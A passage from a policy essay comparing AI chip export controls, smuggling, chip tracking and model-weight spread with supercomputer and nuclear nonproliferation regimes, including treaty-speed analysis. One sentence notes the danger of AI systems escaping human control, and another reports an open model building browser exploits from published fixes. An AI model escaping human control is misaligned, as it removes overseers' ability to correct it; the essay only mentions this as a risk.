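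In mid-1995 the study put the lower end of the range for a control threshold, set by the most powerful uncontrollable machines, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. That still left a usable range, but the study forecast that the lower end would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. Uncontrollable machines would then exceed the starting points of both groups within five years.

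### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a government sets its limit at k times the performance of an ordinary machine, and ordinary machines double in performance every T years. The ordinary machine reaches the limit after

t = T × log₂(k)

years. With a limit of ten times an ordinary machine and a doubling time of two years, t is about 6.6 years. A more generous limit helps surprisingly little, because each doubling of the limit buys only two more years. Even a limit of a hundred times an ordinary machine would last only 13.3 years.

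The calculation assumes that buyers use one processor at a time. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), from the agency that audits the US government for Congress, lists performance scores for processors then on sale. One Intel Pentium III Xeon scored 1,283 MTOPS, and a computer with eight of them scored 8,983, seven times as much. If shops already sell eight-processor machines, most of the tenfold margin is used up before the rule takes effect.

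| What buyers can easily get | Limit compared with that machine | Time until overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10 times | 6.6 years |
| Eight processors in one computer, seven times as fast | 1.4 times | 1 year |
| Sixteen single-processor computers linked at two-thirds efficiency | 0.9 times | Already overtaken |

The American limits also fell behind the technology. In October 1999 a military buyer in China or Russia needed a licence for a computer of 2,000 MTOPS, but single processors from Motorola and AMD already exceeded that.

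### Why Washington kept raising the limit

The president revised the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising the limit almost a thousandfold. These were some of the main steps for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date of announcement | Performance above which exports needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
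| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

From 1996 to 2002 the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months. Officials raised the limit because they believed they could no longer control the computers below the new level. In its 1999 justification to Congress, the government still said that computers at every level had significant military uses and that no safe level existed.

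Clustering, linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem, was the best evidence for that view. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit was 28,000. India, one of the countries the controls covered, already had clusters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

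The evidence on timing is less favourable to the government. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House had justified it by saying that ten named companies would soon be selling computers that powerful, but only one was by May 2002. The claim came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not commissioned its own study of foreign supply. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no such computers to China, Russia or India in 2001.

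Clusters were also a poorer substitute than their scores suggested. They were easy to build but hard to operate, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine, but the State Department still cited clustering as the reason control had failed.

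Mass production probably made raising the limit unavoidable, but industry pressure seems to have made it rise faster than necessary. The United States also raised its limit alone in 2002, while other Wassenaar members kept theirs at 28,000 MTOPS. This gave American exporters an advantage over companies in allied countries that still needed licences.

Officials knew little about where exported computers ended up. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the U.S. government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries, 1,924 of them to China. American staff were supposed to check that buyers used the machines as promised, but the Chinese government decided when they could visit. By January 2002, more than 700 checks were outstanding.

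In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which adds up the speed of a computer's processors after giving each type a weight:

APP = Σ (peak speed × weight)

Speed here means trillions of high-precision calculations per second, or teraflops. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suit scientific simulation, and 0.3 for others. The limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 2.5 teraflops from ordinary processors but only 0.83 from vector processors. This separated specialised supercomputers from commercial servers more accurately than MTOPS had, and it also freed more machines from licensing. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) notes that 28 of the 29 computers the government had licensed for the countries of concern since 2002 would no longer have needed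 a licence.

### Why AI chips brought back a choke point

The supply of the best AI chips depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using lithography machines that print microscopic patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan can therefore control most of the supply if they cooperate. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad using American technology.

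However, a concentrated industry does not guarantee control. American companies also dominated the market for processors in the 1990s, but the US government let civilian buyers in China and Russia import most of them without a licence because they were mass-market goods. AI chips, by contrast, cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and most go to companies that buy them by the thousand for data centres.

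By Goodman and colleagues' criteria, AI chips resemble old mainframes in who makes and buys them, but they resemble personal computers in size, since one fits in a suitcase. They are also designed for clustering, the practice that undermined the earlier controls. A limit on complete computers would therefore achieve little, so the newer rules apply to the chips as well as the servers that contain them.

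### What the rules since 2022 measure

The United States introduced its main controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The original rule covered a chip if it was fast at calculation and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so the rule did not cover them.

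A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the test. It dropped communication speed in favour of performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The two main measures are now

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

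Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying speed by bit length prevents a manufacturer from raising or lowering the score by quoting speed at a different precision. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each below 4,800, and sell them together.

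The 2023 rule also created a "grey zone" of somewhat weaker chips that exporters had to report before shipping. It extended licensing requirements to more than 40 countries because buyers had been routing chips to China through third parties.

### Which chips may go to China

In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls but kept the chips on the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider license applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

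The conditions limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States and barred exports that would reduce the supply to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use them remotely.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says the company has not explained why. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where the government has restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Chinese buyers therefore need their own government's permission as well as an American licence.

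Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to China, and Congress is close to writing that restriction into law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Another, the Match Act, would tighten controls on chip-making equipment and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines already in China. This could matter a great deal because the machines need regular maintenance. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

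### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the controls.

The Commerce Department addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that limit to about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule treats data centres that share their work as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by dividing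 a job between linked sites.

The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later begins renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, its operator must seek permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To comply, operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A buyer could hide behind a shell company, as Khan's customers did, but an operator who rents out hundreds of chips for months has more chance to notice this than a manufacturer who sells one batch of metal parts.

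Without revision, the new limit would gradually start to cover quite small customers as chips improve. If chip performance doubles every two years, 12 million units will correspond to roughly 375 new chips in 2028 and 190 in 2030. The MTOPS limits had the same problem, and the government kept raising them.

The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and no one had enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, and it included a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the new rule removes this control. American policy has thus moved further towards controlling hardware and its use, and away from controlling model weights.

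### Smuggling, and the bill to track chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, partly because records are lacking. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Court cases suggest that the trade is large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips. In a November 2025 case, chips allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia. The November 2026 rule now requires licences for most shipments to both countries, and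 to Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. If the charges are true, these cases give only a minimum for the trade, because they cover only what prosecutors believe they can prove.

The Chip Security Act, the third bill attached to the defence package, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The options include audits of the buyer's premises, statements from the company and location signals from the chip.

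A location check could measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore gets the chip's answer ten milliseconds after sending a message, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip look further away, but could not make it look closer. The chip would need a secret key that nobody could copy, or another machine could answer in its place.

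The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Better evidence that tracking is feasible came on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report where the chips are.

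The bill may still produce a weak system. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose a single method and describes audits only as "periodic". Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit could move incriminating equipment beforehand. This is a fair point, and the IAEA makes short-notice visits for the same reason. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and exporters could keep shipping chips without it until then.

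### Does AI have anything like enriched uranium?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for treating compute as AI's choke point. It contrasts hardware with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share without using them up. Compute is detectable because a large AI data centre needs many chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that suppliers can keep others from obtaining it, and countable, since a government can add up the chips in a building and calculate what they can do.

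AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that AI has no input that can be withheld the way enriched uranium or plutonium can. It accepts that compute is the closest equivalent and that the supply chain is highly concentrated, but says smugglers have still got the best chips into China. It argues that this concentration is probably temporary, because Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to catch up and export controls give them another. The skills to make somewhat less advanced chips are already spreading. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have.

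Supporters of compute controls can reasonably reply that a control can still matter despite smuggling, as Libya's failure with Khan's centrifuges suggests. If chips were as easy to get as the critics suggest, Chinese companies would have little reason to rent them abroad or pay smugglers. Chinese chipmakers have also been slow to catch up. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 rule, the Washington think tank CSIS judged that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term.

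AI Frontiers argues that controls cannot "lock down" the technology, though it does not deny that they can delay a competitor. Its reason is that a cartel of exporters works only while it controls something that others cannot get elsewhere. China's limits on H200 imports support this argument, because a government willing to turn away 600,000 foreign chips must think its own industry can eventually do without them. The government could be mistaken, and the decision will probably slow China's AI companies in the meantime.

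One significant quantity of fissile material removes the main barrier to building a bomb, but AI has no such threshold. AI Frontiers points out that AI's strategic value increases gradually with performance, so a country with half as many chips as its rival is in a weaker position but still benefits from them. If freely available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, a government may not need a large stock of restricted chips.

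Export controls can probably keep a country from assembling as many of the newest chips as the leading American companies have, at least for some years. They are much less likely to keep it from getting the few hundred chips that would run an existing model for a limited number of users. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the uranium enriched for a bomb in 1945 would still be enough for one today.

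In principle, AI chips can also be counted like nuclear fuel assemblies, because an inspector can identify each one and nobody can duplicate it by copying a file. But no international body keeps accounts of AI chips as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Malaysia said in November 2026 that it would make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give its government a national record to compare with exporters' sales figures.

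## How fast a capability spreads once it exists

AI chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, but the models that run on them are files, which spread much faster than anything in the nuclear regime. Ten states have built nuclear weapons in about eighty years, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. The most recent was North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte. A file of that size takes about 13 minutes to copy over a data centre's ten-gigabit connection and about a day over ordinary home broadband. Design files for 3D-printed guns are far smaller and download in seconds.

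The time others take to catch up is a fairer measure of how fast a capability spreads than the time it takes to copy a file, because the recipient of a file still needs a printer or a computer to use it. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Developers of open-weight AI models now match the best closed models in about half a year, and anyone can then download the open-weight models.

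### Why nobody can keep accounts for files

Nuclear accountants look for a shortfall, which works because plutonium taken from a store is no longer there. Suppose a company holds one copy of its model's weights and a thief duplicates it. The company still has one copy and has recorded no receipts or shipments, so the material unaccounted for is zero, as it would be without a theft. Better measurement would not reveal the copying, because the company's records of its own stock are accurate.

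Counting copies does not solve the problem either. Barnett points out that developers normally train a model with many instances of the weights on different chips and save many snapshots along the way, so legitimate copies exist in many places from the start. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider, which matters if an inspector suspects the developer.

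The same difficulty arises when a government or company wants to give up a capability. A state can hand over its fissile material, and inspectors can weigh it and compare the total with production records. A company can show inspectors an empty disk, but it cannot prove that no copy of its model weights exists elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights permanently loses control over them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains that a company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of these things reliably. Governments can still guard weights before a release or theft,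 and they can watch the computers able to run a model, but they cannot later determine by audit how many copies are in circulation.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How much the speed of spread matters depends on what a control is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target applies to the best models at any given time, for instance by limiting how many countries can build them. One with a fixed-capability target applies to a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, however far the best models have advanced beyond it.

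The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of two to six a year. If the first grows fivefold a year and the second falls threefold, then after two years a leading developer uses 25 times as much compute as today, and a follower needs only a ninth as much to match today's best model. A country with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind, but it would also gain abilities that had worried other governments two years earlier.

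To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, governments could manage by tracking large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Soil typically contains about three parts of uranium per million, so the top metre of an 80-hectare farm holds roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. In the real world this is harmless because extracting and enriching it would be far too expensive. In Toner's world, each time the amount needed fell tenfold, a plot a tenth the size would hold enough, and inspectors would have ten times as many plots to check.

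Toner was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner does not reject these measures, but doubts that they can indefinitely prevent a fixed level of capability from spreading. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, though they have a better chance of limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. Toner would use controls mainly to gain time for defensive measures.

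Some people reply that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner accepts that this can partly work in some cases. It seems most promising for software, where a defender may find and fix a flaw quickly. It helps less when a defence requires factories, stockpiles or new equipment in thousands of hospitals, since a better model does not remove the need to build them.

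Toner's argument covers misuse by people, but not the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to that danger.

### How long until a capability fits a budget

If reaching a given capability costs C at first, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the cost after t years is C ÷ r^t. It reaches a budget of B after

t = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(r)

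years. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and a small group can spend $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes about 8.4 years if it falls threefold a year and 4 years if it falls tenfold.

| Yearly fall in cost | From $100 million to $10,000 | From $1 billion to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 3 times | 8.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 4 times | 6.6 years | 8.3 years |
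| 10 times | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 20 times | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |

A high starting cost gives less protection than one might expect. Making the first model ten times as expensive delays the small group by about two years if costs fall threefold each year, and by one year if they fall tenfold. The rate at which costs fall matters much more, and researchers do not know it well.

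A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability fell about threefold a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights falls 60-fold. MIRI forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

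*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 draws on the same three pieces of work, so it adds no independent evidence.

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon get near-perfect scores on any one test. Some trend lines are based on only a few models and give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year. Ho also acknowledges that a doubtful assumption in one of his earlier papers may have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

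Small groups may benefit less than these averages suggest for another reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. If this pattern holds, a group with $10,000 gains much less from new methods than a large company does. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times as large.

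Better training data may favour the followers. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability while using about 3 per cent of its training compute. A follower can therefore benefit from the leader's spending, provided it can obtain output from the leader's model.

These estimates cover the amount of compute needed, but the price of compute also changes. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The evidence is consistent with a capability taking anywhere from two years to more than a decade to spread. Even ten years would be quick for a capability that was at first available only to a few of the world's richest companies.

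### Running a model costs far less than training one

Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A small group that cannot yet afford to train a model can therefore use one as soon as a richer organisation publishes the weights of a model that is good enough, provided the group can pay for the computing to run it.

Running an AI model at a given level of capability is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running models through science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to more efficient methods and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. Over the same period, however, the cost of running the best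 models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and did more computing for each answer.

List prices show a similar trend. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. List prices are a cruder measure because they don't account for improvements in the models or for the larger number of tokens that newer models use.

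AISI found an even larger price difference on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed American model released five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, the closed model cost $12.50 per task and the open one $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may not reflect the real cost of the computing, but buyers care mainly about the price.

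### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Recent measurements mostly put the gap at four to seven months. AISI made the July measurement of hacking ability, and Epoch AI made the others.

| What the test measured | Date published | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, from many benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
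| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, on a separate index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For the May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The test is generous because the open model can pass without scoring higher. Requiring a higher score increases the average gap from four months to six.

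The true gap between open and closed models may be wider still. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best, so the comparison may leave out the most capable models.

AISI's results depend on the kind of task. On 70 short exercises, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In AISI's internal tests during most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

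A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match them. The October measurement shows no sign that the gap has shrunk since then, although it used a different test.

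Open models already have serious capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report from the same month in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim.

The largest open models need several expensive chips, so ordinary users must either rent the hardware or wait longer for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The finding is now more than a year old and may be out of date,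 because the field changes quickly.

All these gaps depend on choices as well as on technology. Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. If they did, and no one replaced them, the models already published would stay in circulation, but anyone who wanted a newer one would have to steal it or wait until they could afford to train one. The cost formula would then matter again.

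### What slows the spread

A file or design is often not enough to build something, because people also need tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that such knowledge is crucial to making a nuclear bomb. If all the designers retired without training successors, the world would, to an important extent, have uninvented nuclear weapons, and a government that later wanted them would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

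An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that design is not the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, but they did not have to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs besides fissile material, including chemists, materials and electronics specialists, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Weak institutions also held Libya back.

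Other research supports the importance of organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that poor management and the difficulty of passing on laboratory skills held back biological weapons programmes that had money and equipment. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or forces armed forces to reorganise. For example, few navies have mastered aircraft carriers, although it is widely known roughly how they work.

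The need for expertise slows the spread of AI models less than that of nuclear weapons, because the developer's skill is built into the model's weights. A nuclear laboratory that stops training designers gradually loses its competence, whereas a model saved today will work just as well in ten years on a suitable computer.

Using a model still takes skill, though how much depends on the task. In hacking, the model can carry out many of the steps itself. AISI's test network had no active defenders, so attacks on it were easier than they would be against a well-protected company. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work, and the barriers Ouagrham-Gormley describes probably matter more there, even if a model can explain what went wrong after each failed attempt.

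Horowitz's argument suggests that armed forces will adopt AI more slowly than the files spread, because they have to change their training, equipment and chains of command. A criminal group has much less to reorganise. This is awkward for a treaty, because governments can sign one but the small groups that face the least delay cannot.

### How fast governments write treaties

Governments usually need years to agree on a treaty. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union presented drafts in 1965, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Negotiators began detailed work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and finished in 1992, and it took effect in 1997.

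Nuclear weapons spread slowly enough that a treaty could take nine years. Between 1961 and 1970, only China and, secretly, Israel joined the four states that already had them. If the cost of training an AI model falls threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $5,000 in nine years.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, give an idea of the current pace of treaty-making. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to start discussing these weapons. In November 2026, 13 years later, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

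A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, so lack of support was not the main obstacle. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can hold up the rest, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the experts take their full two years and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, their developers will have had time to catch up between three and six times.

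Governments can agree on a treaty faster when few of them have much to give up. In June 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It took effect in October 1967. Neither country had put such weapons in orbit, and hardly any other state could have done so. The period when few have a dangerous AI capability may last only from when one company demonstrates it until another publishes a model that has it.

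A slow negotiation can also make a treaty's figures obsolete before anyone signs it. Suppose negotiators cap training runs at the compute a dangerous model needs today, then take two years to finish the text. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the limit will be 100 times too high when the treaty opens for signature. The treaty would therefore have to let a technical body lower the limit without a new negotiation, and governments would have to accept in advance that the rules will reach smaller and smaller computers.

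## Telling peaceful from military use: why some widespread technologies have working treaties

As a treaty limit covered smaller computers, inspectors would have to enter more ordinary businesses, where they might see a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that this problem accounts for much of the history of arms control. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why only some weapons have treaties. In their account, it depends on how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how many other secrets the observer would learn while checking. This explanation competes with the scarcity thesis, because a technology can be common and still be easy to inspect.

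### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Vaynman and Volpe call the first property distinguishability. A technology is highly distinguishable if its military version looks different from the civilian one, developers reach it by a different route, armed forces deploy it differently, and converting one into the other takes a long time. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, governments need more spying or more intrusive inspections to be confident that nobody is cheating.

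The second property, integration, is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is judged by the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, so it overlaps somewhat with availability. High integration makes inspection more dangerous for the inspected state. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it was not secretly making them. They would see production lines that could supply many kinds of military drones in a war, and perhaps the design of a valuable commercial battery. The visit could help an enemy choose targets or a competitor copy the battery.

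Combining the two properties gives four situations. To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They drew on the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and on histories of failed talks. Five of the technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each combination, the table gives the prediction and the number of episodes that produced some kind of agreement.

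| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. 2 of 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970 | Intrusive inspection necessary but tolerable. 3 of 6, such as nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Inspection risky but mostly unnecessary. 16 of 16, such as warships and aircraft | "Dead zone", where inspection is both necessary and unacceptable. 1 of 5, such as cyber weapons |

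States reached no agreement on four of the five technologies in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and motor vehicles. The fifth, biotechnology, has a treaty but no means of checking that states comply with it.

These counts support the theory's claim about distinguishability better than its claim about integration. All 18 episodes with an easily distinguished technology produced an agreement, although the victors in a war imposed three of those agreements on the losers. Only four of the other 11 episodes produced one. Among those 11, agreements were more common for technologies with few uses (three out of six) than for those with many (one out of five), but the difference is too small to prove much.

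The evidence for integration comes mostly from the kind of checking governments accepted. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could see from outside a shipyard what was being built. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but restricted when and where they could take place.

Vaynman and Volpe also scored the episodes themselves, rating 23 as strong support for the theory, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. At least one of the strong ratings looks generous. They rate the absence of a treaty on early firearms as neutral, on the grounds that governments had other reasons not to want one, but rate the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support. Governments seem unlikely ever to have badly wanted a ban on military lorries and given up because of inspections.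 That leaves cyber weapons, drones and space as the real failures.

### Why the superpowers never banned anti-satellite weapons

Vaynman and Volpe examine space more closely than any other failure. In the 1960s satellites did only a few things, and American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. The Outer Space Treaty could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections.

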